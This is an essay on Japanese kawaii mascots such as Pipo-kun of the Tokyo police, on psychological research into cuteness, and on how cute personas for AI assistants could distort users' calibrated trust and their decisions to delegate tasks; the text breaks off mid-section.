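# Kawaii Mascots and Cute AI Assistants: How Cuteness Softens Fear and What It Does to Trust

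## Kawaii, official mascots and justified trust

Kawaii is the Japanese word for things that are cute, small, gentle and lovable, and for the style of drawing and design that aims at those qualities. Japanese companies, towns, ministries and police use kawaii characters as mascots. Pipo-kun, a smiling, mouse-like figure, represents the Tokyo police, who are armed and can arrest people. In 2026 AI companies began using similar characters, including Jolly and Dots, to represent assistants that act on users' accounts and can have access to their inboxes.

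A police mascot and a cute AI assistant both look harmless, but the police force or program behind the character can do harm. Someone who relaxes at the sight of the character may have been too nervous before, in which case relaxing is sensible, or may have been right to be careful. People can't tell which from the drawing, because it would look the same either way. Judging a mascot therefore requires studying separately how cuteness affects people's feelings and how reliable and safe the police force or program is.

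### What the word covers

English writers usually translate kawaii as "cute", which is close but loses some of the meaning. *From Hello Kitty to Cod Roe Kewpie* (Sato, 2009) cites three senses from the dictionary *Kōjien*: pitiable, lovable, and small and beautiful. In Sato's reading, a kawaii thing is weak and needs the viewer's kindness, and much of the pleasure comes from the viewer's attachment to it. As early as the tenth century, the court lady Sei Shōnagon included chicks, sparrows, doll furniture and a baby's face drawn on a melon in a list of things she found *utsukushi*, a word that overlaps with the modern kawaii. A police force is neither weak nor in need of kindness, so it is odd for one to use this style.

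Kawaii is also a feeling as well as a look. Wang and Seaborn (2024), in *Kawaii Computing*, reviewed 69 studies of kawaii in robots, virtual characters and other interactive systems, and they describe it as a positive emotional response that company and setting can heighten, at least among Japanese people. They also found the field careless with its central term. Only 17 of the 69 studies defined it explicitly, and most of those wrote that it means Japanese cuteness and left it there. So two experiments on "kawaii" robots may have tested rather different things, and a finding about a helpless, baby-like robot need not hold for a jokey one. (The infant features that people tend to find cute, such as a large head and big eyes, go by the name of baby schema.)

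In *Sweet Spots*, a late-1990s study of Japanese advertising, Riessland does not think a single definition of cute exists either, and works with three uses of the word instead: funny, pure and harmless. Harmlessness matters most to an institution with power over people.

### From girls' handwriting to bank cards

A few Japanese companies had cute logos early on. The dairy firm Morinaga adopted a cherub in 1905, and the firm now known for Kewpie mayonnaise took the Kewpie baby doll as its emblem in 1922. Kawaii became a mass culture much later, and English-language writing on it regularly relies on Sharon Kinsella's chapter *Cuties in Japan* (1995). The culture began in the 1970s, when students, mostly girls, took up a round, childlike handwriting and bought pencils and notebooks with characters on them. Sanrio, which started selling Hello Kitty goods in 1975, built its business in this market.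 In the 1980s, pop idols such as Matsuda Seiko brought the style to television with pastel clothes and childish talk.

Kinsella saw this as defiance. She argued that young women with few choices for adult life were declining to grow up on schedule, and she called the style "anti-social" because it ignored the values that held Japanese working life together. Rose (2020), in *Child's Play?*, argues that the nuances of kawaii fashion need a fresh account 25 years on. That criticism is more about how well Kinsella's chapter fits present-day dress than about its picture of the 1970s and 1980s. An anecdote from Sato shows how far this way of thinking had spread by the end of the 1980s. When the Shōwa Emperor died in 1989, thousands of people gathered outside the imperial residence to pray, and groups of teenage girls among them remarked that the emperor was cute.

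Japanese banks had traditionally presented themselves as staid and reliable, but in the 1980s they began to print cartoon animals on bankbooks and credit cards. Kinsella counted 23 banks, 14 stockbrokers and 7 insurance companies that used such characters. One regional savings bank even renamed itself Tomato Bank.

There is some dispute about why banks adopted cartoon mascots. Suzuki Akira, a sales promotion director at the advertising agency Dentsū, thought the cartoons were meant to restore some of the warmth lost when cash machines replaced counter clerks. Riessland finds this insufficient, because stockbrokers and insurers also adopted mascots and had lost less face-to-face business. He thinks the firms wanted to attract young working women, who had money and liked the characters. But he accepts Suzuki's explanation for the case closest to today's AI assistants, the small cartoon clerk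 that many cash machines displayed on the screen. The clerk smiled and bowed while a recorded voice spoke the polite formulas that a human clerk would have used.

Riessland also proposes that customers who see a character throughout a bank and on its leaflets come to associate the two. He suggests that any warmth they feel for Snoopy then passes to the bank, making it seem less intimidating. This is an interpretation of advertisements that Riessland did not test on customers, and he concedes that it is hard to judge how much of the bond really forms. His main evidence is that the banks kept using the characters, which shows what marketing departments believed but is weaker evidence of what customers felt.

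According to Sato, companies and bureaucracies with a formal manner, including the public broadcaster NHK, adopted cute mascots during the economic slump of the 1990s to soften their image. Riessland argues that cuteness has a different effect in government leaflets on fires and earthquakes. While a bank's cartoon makes the bank seem kinder, a cartoon of a sleeper who has set the bed alight makes the fire seem less frightening and does little for the fire brigade's image. Another of his examples is a 1996 poster in which the police of Kanagawa Prefecture, who were looking for seven members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyō, put photographs of the suspects' faces on the bodies of little black devils with wings and forked tails. He thinks the poster warned people without unsettling them because it moved the suspects into a comic-strip world.

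These two effects are different, and an AI company's mascot could have either. It might persuade people that the company or its software means well, or it might make the possible damage seem smaller.

Some scholars are suspicious of the first effect. Brian McVeigh, whom Riessland quotes, argued in 1996 that a superior who acts cute towards subordinates has found "a method of appearing non-threatening", and so gains their confidence and perhaps control over them. Madge agrees that kawaii is popular largely because it denies the power in a relationship, but insists that it also has a nonconforming, escapist side. McVeigh and Kinsella reach nearly opposite conclusions about the same style, but they were looking at different people. A police headquarters that acts cute has much more power to hide than a schoolgirl does.

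### Yuru-kyara

Most official mascots are yuru-kyara. The illustrator and critic Miura Jun coined the name from *yurui*, meaning loose or slack, and *kyara*, meaning character. Occhi (2012) explains that yuru-kyara are loose in the sense of being wobblier and less finished than commercial characters such as Hello Kitty, and that they are meant to interest people in a place, organization or event. Usually, a person in a life-size costume plays the character.

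Official mascots are very common in Japan. Police forces, tax offices, libraries and prisons have created them, and the South China Morning Post put the national total in the thousands. One website lists 3,500, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Meet Koronon*. Nobody seems to have kept a firm count. The South China Morning Post put Osaka's total at 45, while Gulf News' *Japan's cuddly mascots face the sack* put it at 92, including separate characters for tax payment and childcare services.

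In 2014 the finance ministry examined 105 tax-funded organisations that had made their own mascots, found that most "had no clear purpose" (The Star, 2014), and told local authorities to cut back. Mascots have remained popular with the public. Organisers invited nearly 220 of them to a gathering in the city of Hanyu in November 2026, and Japan Today's *Mascot-mad fans flock to meetup of 200 characters in Japan* quotes a city official as saying that 80,000 people had come the year before.

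Crowds at a festival show that people like the costumes, but none of these numbers measures whether a mascot changes how people regard the office that pays for it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the health ministry used a mascot named Quaran to remind people to quarantine. Chris Carlier, who documents Japanese mascots online, said that such characters "help take the edge off" grim subjects. He may well be right, but Smithsonian magazine notes that the effect is hard to measure because the mascots were urging social distancing where people already practised it.

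### Assistants, agents and their personas

An AI assistant answers requests in ordinary language. An AI agent carries out tasks itself, such as sending an email or preparing a purchase, using accounts the user has let it access. Many products do both, and a user can switch from one to the other by pressing a button that grants access to a mailbox. The difference is still large, because a user who asks for advice can usually spot a bad answer before acting on it, while an agent may have sent the message before the user notices a mistake.

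The persona is the character that an assistant presents through its looks, name, voice and manner of speaking, and these parts have different origins. An illustrator draws the picture. A language model generates the words, and developers shape its manner through training and written instructions. A company could replace a picture of a fuzzy toy with a grey square without changing any answers. If it kept the toy but retrained the model to sound warmer, the content of the answers might change along with the tone.

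An experiment that varies only a character's picture cannot show the effect of friendly speech, and vice versa. The permissions the user grants determine what the agent can access, regardless of how the character looks or speaks.

Tokyo residents also see the police mascot, Pipo-kun, separately from the police. They see him on posters and meet officers elsewhere, so they can judge the officers by how they behave. An AI agent's character appears in the same window as the system that acts, which makes it harder to like the character while staying detached about the system.

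### What it means for trust to be justified

Wariness is reluctance to approach, believe or rely on something that might cause harm. Trust is more than the absence of wariness, since someone can find a program unthreatening and still doubt that it can book a flight. Much research on automation uses the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

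Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Trust can therefore rise without any change in what people do. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may decide that doing so is not worth the effort. When people rate a cute robot as trustworthy on a questionnaire, their ratings measure the attitude but do not show whether they would give the robot a password.

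Lee and See are mainly concerned with calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. In one case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of undertrust, operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. For an agent with access to private accounts, calibrated trust has to take in safety as well as skill, because an agent can complete its task and leak a document along the way.

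Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between more and less capable systems. Specificity is how far that trust is tied to particular functions, so that a user might rely on an agent to sort mail but not to pay bills. A mascot seems unhelpful on both counts, because a poor agent can have as charming a face as a good one, and the same face appears whether the agent is sorting mail or paying bills. Cuteness can also influence trust, since Lee and See hold that trust grows partly through feeling, not only through analysis of a system's performance.

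### When to delegate

A little arithmetic makes "justified" more exact. Suppose that a success would gain the user B, that a failure would cost C, and that leaving the task alone would bring neither. If the chance of success is p, then handing over the task yields on average

p × B − (1 − p) × C.

This is positive only when p is greater than C/(B + C), so the user should delegate only above that threshold. The more harm a failure does relative to the benefit of a success, the closer the threshold is to 1.

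Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 10 and C is 90, as might suit an agent that saves some time with email but could send something confidential to the wrong person. The threshold is then 90/100, or 0.90. If the agent succeeds 85% of the time, a user who knows this should decline, because delegating would lose 5 points per task on average (8.5 gained, less 13.5 lost).

Cuteness could mislead this user in two ways, which roughly match Riessland's bank and his fire leaflet. A friendly character might raise the user's estimate of the agent's chance of success from 0.85 to 0.92. The user then delegates, expecting to gain 2 points per task, and loses 5. Or the character might leave that estimate alone but make failure seem less serious, so that the user puts its cost at 30. The user's threshold for delegating then falls to 30/40, or 0.75, and the agent's 85% success rate seems well above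 it. The real loss is still 5 points per task. A survey that measured only how capable people thought the agent was would miss this second mistake.

But suppose the agent succeeds 97% of the time, and an overly wary user also puts the figure at 0.85. This user declines to delegate and forgoes an average gain of 7 points per task. If the same character raises that estimate to 0.92, the user delegates and is better off, even though 0.92 is still too low. The character had the same effect on both users and carried no information about the difference between their agents.

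The rule is a simplification. It uses averages, which are a poor guide when a single failure would be ruinous, and it omits harm to third parties unless the user includes it in C. But it does distinguish the believed cost of a failure from the actual cost. Suppose the developer of the 85% agent has the user approve each message before it is sent, and this lowers the average cost of a failure from 90 to 30. The threshold is again 0.75, but now it is correct, and the user who delegates gains 4 points per task, minus the effort of reading the messages.

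## How Pipo-kun softens the image of the Tokyo police

For almost forty years, the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department has used Pipo-kun, a mouse-like cartoon character, to seem more approachable. A resident with a stolen bicycle or a threatening neighbour has to decide whether to involve the police, who may solve the problem or may ask awkward questions and achieve nothing. Deciding whether to delegate a task to an AI agent is similar.

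### An orange mouse with an antenna

Tokyo's police department adopted Pipo-kun in 1987. He is orange and fuzzy, with large eyes, oversized ears and an antenna on his head. *The People's Police* (Schieder, 2015) explains that his name combines the English words "people" and "police". The suffix *-kun* marks him as male.

Each of his odder features has an official meaning. His eyes see into every corner of society, his ears hear the voices of Tokyo's residents, and his antenna quickly picks up changes in the public, according to the profile summarised in SoraNews24's *Tokyo police force mascot Pipo-kun anthropomorphises into muscly man in new anime* (2017). A placard at the museum gives nearly the same explanation. Gizmodo's *Japan's Police Mascots Include Robots and Sentient Grain* describes the gull mascot of the police in neighbouring Kanagawa, whose helmet has wings that serve as ears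 for citizens' voices and catch their dreams.

Without the drawing, the official explanation of Pipo-kun's features would describe surveillance. Schieder remarks that all human activity is subject to the character's control, by eye, ear and antenna. The explanation presents the same watching and listening as care, which has some basis, since police need to notice problems and listen to residents. But none of his features represents a limit on the watching. None refers to complaints about officers either, although the department accepts them and its newsletter, *Kōhō Keishichō* (2019), tells residents where to send them.

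The idea of the police as caregivers is about a century older than the mascot. Schieder cites a popular 1876 police textbook by Kawaji Toshiyoshi, whom the museum honours as the founder of Japan's modern police. Kawaji compared the nation to a family in which the government was the parents, the people were the children and the police were the children's dry nurse. Pipo-kun reverses the police's role by making them look like a child.

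Pipo-kun also has parents, grandparents, a brother and a sister. The travel blogger Muza-chan photographed a painting of the family at Azabu Police Station and thought that few people knew they existed (*Japanese mascots, Pipo-kun and family*, 2017).

### Safe houses, quizzes and stuffed toys

Children often meet Pipo-kun in lessons about safety. The department posts short cartoons on YouTube, including one from 2017 that teaches children about strangers. There are also places called "Pipo-kun's House", marked with a sticker. Nishitokyo City (2022), in the west of Tokyo, told children they could take refuge in one if somebody accosted, groped or followed them, or if they felt uneasy on the way to school or while playing.

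The mascot on the sticker helps a frightened child find a safe place quickly, because a familiar face is easier to spot than a line of text. The child's safety still depends on the people inside.

For adults, the autumn 2019 newsletter had a true-or-false traffic quiz to do "with Pipo-kun", alongside an article on safe driving for older people. It also offered a hundred readers a Pipo-kun version of a phone call recorder, and warned about callers who mention money or cash cards. The same issue had appeals for help with open criminal investigations and a notice about new rules on organised crime.

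Pipo-kun is also popular as a stuffed toy. Sales stopped in April 2024, when the factory closed because its workers were aging, and the remaining dolls fetched high prices on online flea markets. According to Jiji Press' *Sales of Stuffed Peopo, Tokyo Police Mascot, to Be Resumed*, a new manufacturer planned to have them back on sale a year later. Like the crowds at mascot festivals, the high prices show that people like the character, but a buyer may have no opinion of the police.

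### Where the rules allow him to appear

The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department created Pipo-kun and his family to deepen its bonds with residents and to help police work run smoothly, according to its *Guidelines for Using the Symbol Mascot* (1988), an internal order to its offices. Under the order, officers could put the characters on business cards, posters, stationery, banners, balloons and soft toys, and use them in traffic-safety and crime-prevention campaigns. Pipo-kun had to have the leading role whenever the family appeared.

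Officers may not use the mascot on warnings, summonses or other documents that exercise police authority. They also may not display his posters and stickers in places the police regulate, such as adult-entertainment businesses. The order gives no reasons. Perhaps the department worried that the mascot would make a summons look less serious, or that people would dislike him if they saw him on one.

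Either way, the rule helps people recognise a document that can get them into trouble. A comparable rule for an AI agent would remove the cute character from the screen where a user grants the agent access to an inbox. But the rule also means that residents meet Pipo-kun mainly when the police want nothing unpleasant from them. Anyone who judged the police by those occasions would be relying on a very favourable sample.

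### How liking for a mouse could become liking for the police

It is hard to feel fond of a large number of strangers, a chain of command and a body of law, which is what a police force is. Pipo-kun gives people a single face to have feelings about. An officer on a poster could do the same, but officers sometimes misbehave. In *Softening Power*, a review of how organisations use cuteness, Macpherson and Bryant (2018) list control over the image as a traditional advantage of invented characters over human spokespeople. They add that the internet has weakened this advantage, because fans now redraw characters as they please.

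SoraNews24's *Tokyo couple caught making stickers with police mascot flipping bird* (2022) reported that the Tokyo police accused a couple of trademark violation over unauthorised stickers that showed Pipo-kun raising his middle finger. The police used their enforcement powers to keep their mascot looking gentle.

Pipo-kun's size also makes the police less intimidating. In a real encounter, the officer has the gun and the legal authority, but a resident who looks at the small, mousey mascot briefly feels like the stronger party. The department also has people meet him in settings where nothing bad is likely to happen. At its museum, a statue of him with outstretched arms stands outside the entrance, and children inside can put on small uniforms and pose in police vehicles.

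After enough of these meetings, residents' affection for Pipo-kun is supposed to extend to the police, much as Riessland thought that warmth for Snoopy passed to the bank. The technique depends on this transfer, but there is less evidence for it than for the earlier steps. The 1988 order documents the harmless settings, and anyone can see the mascot's face and size, but evidence of a transfer would have to come from how residents feel about the police.

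Some support comes from interviews Madge held in Nagoya between 1995 and 1997. People from consumer groups told her that text-only warnings seemed distant or irrelevant to them. One woman in her thirties said she was likely to ignore a warning without a kawaii character. Others said that a road sign apologising for construction work wasn't truly apologetic without one. The interviewees were describing their own habits, and they were talking about notices in general, not about the police. Still, the interviews suggest that a cartoon can make an official message feel closer. Worryingly, people also found messages with characters more honest, although a drawing has no bearing on whether a message is true.

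Madge thought the government was using a kawaii front to appear to give up its authoritarian past, then corrected this to "concealing" it.

### Two accounts of cuteness and power

Sabine Frühstück, who teaches Japanese cultural studies at the University of California, Santa Barbara, similarly told the news site Quartz that Pipo-kun's role is to make an organisation that sometimes has to exercise state violence "look unthreatening, warm, and fuzzy". She argues that people in Japan abhor violence in everyday life, so the police have to handle their own capacity for it with great care. She thinks the character appeals especially to children but is effective with adults too.

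Pipo-kun can soften the image of the Tokyo police without anyone lying, because the police do help people and the mascot represents that part of the job. Quartz reports that the police can also hold a suspect for up to 23 days without bringing charges, and that critics have accused them of using force to extract confessions.

The museum behind the statue is similarly selective. Schieder found that its displays leave out the 1950s disputes over police violence against strikers and protesters. The mass demonstrations of 1960 against a revised security treaty with the United States, during which the student Kanba Michiko died, appear in a single photograph. Its caption describes the police as "protecting the Diet", Japan's parliament, from "screaming" demonstrators. Another display commemorates an officer who died after facing student protesters at Nihon University in 1968. Schieder points out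 that many students were also injured in the campus conflicts of those years.

She also recalls a 1958 parliamentary hearing at which Nakano Bunmon, a member of the conservative governing party, questioned whether the police were sincere in trying to win over the public. He said that during the war he had believed the people who said "just trust us", and they had led everyone astray. Now the police were saying the same thing, and he could not trust them. He wanted them to earn that trust. Pipo-kun appeared almost thirty years later, but Nakano's complaint applies to him fairly well, because a likeable drawing doesn't give people a reason to trust the police.

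Brian McVeigh, the anthropologist who warned about superiors who act cute, extends that warning to Japanese state agencies, educators and large companies. In a passage from 2000 that Macpherson and Bryant quote, he argues that these institutions associate themselves with babies, talking animals and pretty colours, and so convince people that they are "in fact not intimidating". He draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that power often has to work unseen and can give pleasure to the people under it. Macpherson and Bryant also connect the argument to the psychoanalyst Takeo Doi, who saw Japanese social relations as a web of mutual dependence like that between mother and child. On that view, it is not odd for a police force to present itself as a nurse in its textbook and as an infant on its posters.

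Macpherson and Bryant think such critics credit official cuteness with "too much iniquity and too much influence". They say that whether readers share McVeigh's worry, and how strongly, depends on how suspicious they are of authority and how much power they think mass media have over opinion. The electricity company Tepco dropped its mascot after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, from which Macpherson and Bryant infer that cuteness can't defuse a crisis that grave. They also see good uses for it, such as road signs with babyish characters that get drivers to slow down.

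They are right about influence, at least in the sense that McVeigh describes how cuteness could make control easier but does not measure whether it does. The police's own order gives McVeigh some support on iniquity, because one of its stated aims was smoother police work, though that is not always bad for residents.

### Why the police might want to be less frightening

People who fear police officers may not report a crime or ask for help. For example, a child who is too scared of uniforms to tell an officer that a man followed her home gets no help, and the man is free to do it again. When people fear officers more than the actual danger warrants, a friendly character that reduces the fear does some good.

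There is also some truth in Pipo-kun's friendly image. Officers at *kōban*, the miniature police stations on street corners in Japanese cities, give directions to tourists and passers-by. Residents generally see the police as helpful and easy to reach, according to Quartz. Frühstück agrees that officers are polite, get on well with the neighbourhood and "look like the helpers they fashion themselves as". In a 2010 book about a murder case, the journalist Richard Lloyd Parry called them the cuddliest police in the world and said the cords that tie their handguns to their uniforms are like those on a child's mittens.

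Pipo-kun's friendly image fairly represents the officer at the kōban. But a suspect under interrogation is dealing with the same institution and has good reason to be careful about what to say, because detention can last for weeks. Calibrated trust would therefore be high when someone asks for directions or reports a theft, and lower when they are under suspicion. Pipo-kun may encourage a nervous victim to go to the police, but he may also leave a suspect too relaxed to ask for a lawyer. Nobody seems to have collected data on which happens more often.

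### Soldiers, a prison and an AI police chief

Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, has a mascot called Prince Pickles, a boy with a round head and saucer eyes. Frühstück (2009), in *To Protect Japan's Peace We Need Guns and Rockets*, traces him to comics that the defence agency's public relations division began publishing in the early 1990s, as part of a campaign designed by the advertising company Dentsū. Quartz's date of 2007 is therefore too late. According to Time's *Sayonara, Samurai*, he accompanied Japanese troops to Iraq in 2004.

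The comics' clear political message is that even a country at peace must have a defence force. At the start, the prince believes that a peaceful country needs no army. He visits the Broccoli Kingdom, which has given up its army and kept only a border police force. An evil neighbouring empire then invades the kingdom to steal its food. The prince takes command of his father's soldiers, drives the invaders back from his own country's borders and changes his mind about armies. Frühstück notes that the story never mentions Japan or shows a flag, although whether Japan should have armed forces at all is contested under its pacifist constitution. The Tokyo police, by contrast, have never had to use Pipo-kun to argue that the city needs a police force.

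Like Riessland's fire leaflet, Prince Pickles also makes the danger itself look mild. The Japan Times' *SDF deploys perky mascot to boast cuddly image* (2007) describes him posing beside tanks, sliding down ropes from helicopters and greeting cheerful Iraqis. That year, the psychiatrist Rika Kayama said the authorities found it easier to win acceptance with characters than to "explain the facts".

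But the Self-Defense Forces don't hide their weapons from everyone. More than 50,000 people a year watched their live-fire demonstration near Mount Fuji, Frühstück reports, and visitors could buy Prince Pickles dolls from stalls behind the stands. Later comics dropped the fairy tale. In *Go for it, future Self-Defense Officer!*, Spremberg (2023) studied 14 comics that the defence ministry published for children between 2006 and 2019, and found that they began to show soldiers openly in 2007 or 2008. Most of the main characters were of primary-school age, which suggests that the intended readers were too. The cute prince may have prepared the public for real soldiers, but opinion may equally have shifted for other reasons, such as the help that soldiers gave after natural disasters.

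In 2013, the prison at Asahikawa introduced Katakkuri-chan, a sweet-faced mascot with a flower hat, according to Quartz. The argument about people too scared to seek help hardly applies here, because prisoners don't choose to come in. The mascot is presumably meant for people outside the prison.

Osaka's police have a newer character, AIko, whose name combines "AI" with a common ending for Japanese women's names. She has a young woman's voice, a friendly face and a police chief's badge. Toshinori Hirano, a visiting professor of cybersecurity who had advised the force, created her, and she debuted on its YouTube channel in late May 2026. The South China Morning Post's *Meet AIko* (2026) reports that she warns viewers about fraudsters who pose as romantic partners, police officers or celebrities with investment tips. People under 65 made up nearly half of Osaka's fraud victims the previous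 year, and the force hopes to reach them on a platform they already use.

Unlike the other mascots, AIko teaches people how to tell a real police officer from a fake one. People who are fond of the police in general are good targets for fraudsters who pretend to be officers. In one video she says that "No police officers show their IDs and arrest warrants online", so viewers can recognize a fraud if somebody sends them a warrant by phone. A friendly face alone can't help them do that. The newspaper gives no figures on whether her viewers lose less money.

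### Evidence on trust in the police

All 47 prefectural police forces in Japan have a mascot, and some say openly that they hope theirs will win trust or affection. Kyoto Prefectural Police's *On the Use of the Kyoto Prefectural Police Symbol Mascots* (2016) instructs officers to use the force's two characters to build a police force that residents trust and feel close to. Akita Prefectural Police say the name of their second mascot, Ai-chan, expresses the hope that the people of the prefecture will love her.

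It is much less clear whether any of this works. Schieder, Frühstück, and Macpherson and Bryant report no survey or experiment showing that a mascot changed people's trust in the police. Their evidence is mostly the characters themselves, the official explanations of them, and the settings where people meet them. This is good evidence of what the authorities want, but it can't show whether Tokyo residents trust their police more because of Pipo-kun or like Pipo-kun because they already trusted the police.

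Hiroshi Nittono, a psychologist at Osaka University who studies cuteness, told Quartz that he doesn't think a mascot directly makes people more obedient to the authority behind it. He finds it plausible that people form a better impression of the authority and take more interest in what it does. This may in turn make them more likely to obey, he adds, because people tend to prefer a familiar group to strangers. This is an informed guess, and a study could find that mascots improve people's impression of an authority without making them more obedient.

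Researchers could test some of this by comparing prefectures, because their police forces adopted mascots at different times (Tokyo in 1987, Akita in 1989, Miyagi in 1992). If comparable opinion surveys survive from those years, they could show whether trust rose in each prefecture after its mascot appeared and stayed flat in prefectures that did not yet have one. An experiment would give clearer evidence. The police could send households a leaflet about fraud, with Pipo-kun on a random half of the copies, then ask recipients how much they trusted the police and count how many rang the advice line. To find out whether any extra trust was deserved, researchers would also have to ask the callers whether the police had helped.

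## How cuteness changes what people feel and judge

Nobody seems to have run that kind of experiment with Pipo-kun, but psychologists have tested several of the steps by which a cute drawing could change what people think of an organisation. For that to happen, the character's features have to make people feel something, the feeling has to affect how they judge the character, and that judgement has to carry over to the organisation. Most of the research used babies, puppies and human faces, so applying it to mascots takes some guesswork.

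### Lorenz's baby schema

In 1943 Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian who studied animal behaviour, proposed that certain infant features make adults feel affection and want to give care. These features, which he called the baby schema, are a large head, a high, protruding forehead, big eyes, chubby cheeks, a small nose and mouth, short, thick limbs and a plump body. Lorenz thought the response was innate. It could have evolved because a helpless infant is more likely to survive if the adults around it want to look after it.

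Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, point out that Lorenz compiled his list by eye, without measuring anything. Later researchers tested the list with simple line drawings or with photographs of different babies, who also differed in traits such as hair and eye colour.

Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, avoided both problems by altering photographs of real babies. They made three versions of each of 17 faces. One had a rounder face, a higher forehead, bigger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth, another had the opposite changes, and the third was unaltered. They kept every change within the normal range for infants. American students saw each of the 51 pictures for four seconds. The final analysis included 62 students who rated how cute each baby was and a separate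 group of 44 who rated how much they would like to take care of it.

The students found the babies with exaggerated infant features the cutest and those with reduced features the least cute. Their wish to care for the babies followed the same order. Men and women agreed about cuteness, but only women wanted to care for the babies with exaggerated features more than for the unaltered ones.

This is good evidence that the features cause both responses. It doesn't show that finding a baby cute makes someone want to look after it, because no student answered both questions. The students also knew they would see several versions of each baby, so some may have guessed what the experiment was about, and none of them had to look after a baby.

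People respond in a similar way to some manufactured objects. Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn't It Cute*, gave pictures of car fronts babyish proportions, for example by enlarging the headlights, and recorded the facial muscles of 57 people who looked at them. The muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile was more active when people saw the babyish cars, and the effect was just as strong when they saw them a second time. The result suggests that a designer can produce the response without drawing a baby, although two viewings are few compared with decades of police posters.

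### Nittono's two layers

Many kawaii things don't look like babies. In a 2011 survey by Namiha Ihara and Hiroshi Nittono, people described smiles, hearts, pastel colours and accessories as kawaii but not childlike. *The two-layer model of 'kawaii'* (Nittono, 2016) offers an explanation. In this model, the lower layer is a positive emotion linked to the wish to protect and nurture others, which began as affection for babies and exists in every culture. The upper layer is Japanese culture, which has strengthened the emotion and extended it to many more objects. Nittono thinks two Japanese tendencies helped: a liking for small things, and *amae*, the wish to win other people's love and acceptance.

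Nittono later wrote in IAFOR's talk summary *Beyond Cuteness* that feeling something is cute has no direct link to nurturing. He now prefers to describe the feeling as a more general positive emotion that makes people sociable and draws them towards things.

If kawaii is partly a feeling in the viewer, the same picture can become more or less kawaii without changing. A summary of Nittono's research from Osaka University (2026) reports that people who learn something bad about a child's personality find the same face less cute. Osaka University's *Discovered a new feature* (2026) reports that people in Japan and the United States found objects cuter when someone was touching them, and found the person touching them cuter too. A photograph of a child hugging Pipo-kun might therefore make him seem cuter than he does on his own, and news of a police scandal might make him seem less cute, although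 nobody has tested either with a mascot.

### Kittens and tweezers

If cuteness makes people protective, it might also make them careful. Sherman, Haidt and Coan tested this in 2009 with the children's game *Operation*, in which players use tweezers to remove plastic body parts from a patient without touching the edges of the holes. People's scores improved more after a slide show of puppies and kittens than after one of adult dogs and cats.

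In *The Power of Kawaii* (2012), Nittono, Fukushima and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 Japanese students and also timed them. Each student tried to remove 14 pieces, spent a minute and a half ranking photographs of either baby or adult animals, and then played again. Students who had ranked baby animals removed 44% more pieces on average the second time and took 12% longer. Those who had ranked adult animals removed 12% more and took about the same time as before.

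Another 48 students had three minutes to count how often a given digit appeared in each of a series of grids. Scores rose by about 16% after pictures of baby animals, but by only about 1% after pictures of adult animals or appetising food. Students rated the food pictures as more pleasant than the baby animals, so a good mood alone can't explain the improvement. They also worked faster after seeing the baby animals, whereas students in the tweezers task had slowed down.

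Nittono and colleagues thought cute pictures might narrow people's attention, which would help with both tasks. They showed another 36 students large letters made of small letters and asked them to find an H or a T, which could be either the large letter or the small ones. People usually notice the large letter sooner. After students looked at pictures of baby animals, this advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. This evidence is weaker because the overall test for a difference between the three sets of pictures narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07), although a more targeted comparison passed it.

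Attempts to repeat the carefulness effect have had mixed results. *Effects of Perceiving Kawaii/Cuteness on Subjective, Behavioral, and Physiological Responses* (Ihara and Nittono, 2025), a review of 86 papers, cites a 2020 study in which students again did better at the tweezers game after seeing baby animals. In a 2021 study, pictures of baby animals improved men's basketball free throws but not women's.

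Ziv and Fox (2022), in *Viewing Cute Images Does Not Affect Performance of Computerized Reaction Time Tasks*, found no benefit among 98 people who did two key-pressing tasks online. Participants had rated the baby animals only slightly cuter than the adult ones (4.1 against 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 5), which might explain the result. But Fox and Ziv (2022), in *The effects of viewing cute images*, tried again with 164 people and a much bigger gap in cuteness (4.2 against 2.7), and the puppies still made no difference to performance.

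The studies that found no effect were larger and preregistered. The positive results came from groups of about two dozen people or fewer, in which a few big improvements can raise the average a lot. Still, pressing keys quickly is a different skill from using tweezers, so cute pictures may well help with delicate handwork. There is less reason to think they make someone read a permission screen carefully.

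### Care or company

Gary Sherman and Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2011 that cuteness is mainly an invitation to socialise. On their view, a cute creature makes people friendly, eager to interact and inclined to think about what is going on in its mind. Lorenz described caring as a direct response to cuteness, whereas Sherman and Haidt see it as something that sometimes follows from this social interest. An essay on cute design from ITP, an arts and technology programme at New York University, gives the example of people meeting someone else's cute pet. They crouch down and talk to it in a silly voice, but they don't usually try to bathe it or take it to the vet.

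The students' wish to take care of the babies in Glocker's study seems to support Lorenz. But the experimenters asked only about care, so a student who wanted to play with a baby could express that only by answering about care. The digit-counting result is hard to explain with a purely social account of carefulness, because counting digits involves neither helping nor company. Nittono and colleagues did not think it refuted Sherman and Haidt, since cuteness could both make people sociable and affect their attention.

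If Lorenz is right, people should see a cute mascot as weak and in need of their help. If Sherman and Haidt are right, people should want to spend time with the mascot and be quick to attribute thoughts and feelings to it. Attributing human traits to something that isn't human is called anthropomorphism, and it matters more for a character that can reply than for one on a poster.

Sherman and Haidt's view better fits how people treat mascots. Festival visitors want to meet the costumed characters, and probably few think the person inside needs looking after. But the wish to protect and the wish for company often occur together, and researchers have not yet separated them well.

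### Baby-faced adults

People judge others mainly on warmth (whether they have good intentions) and competence (whether they can carry them out). Emotion Researcher's *The Negative Side of Disgust* cites a 2002 study by Susan Fiske and colleagues in which most social groups rated high on at least one of the two, but homeless people and drug addicts rated low on both. Because the two judgements are separate, a character can seem kind without seeming capable.

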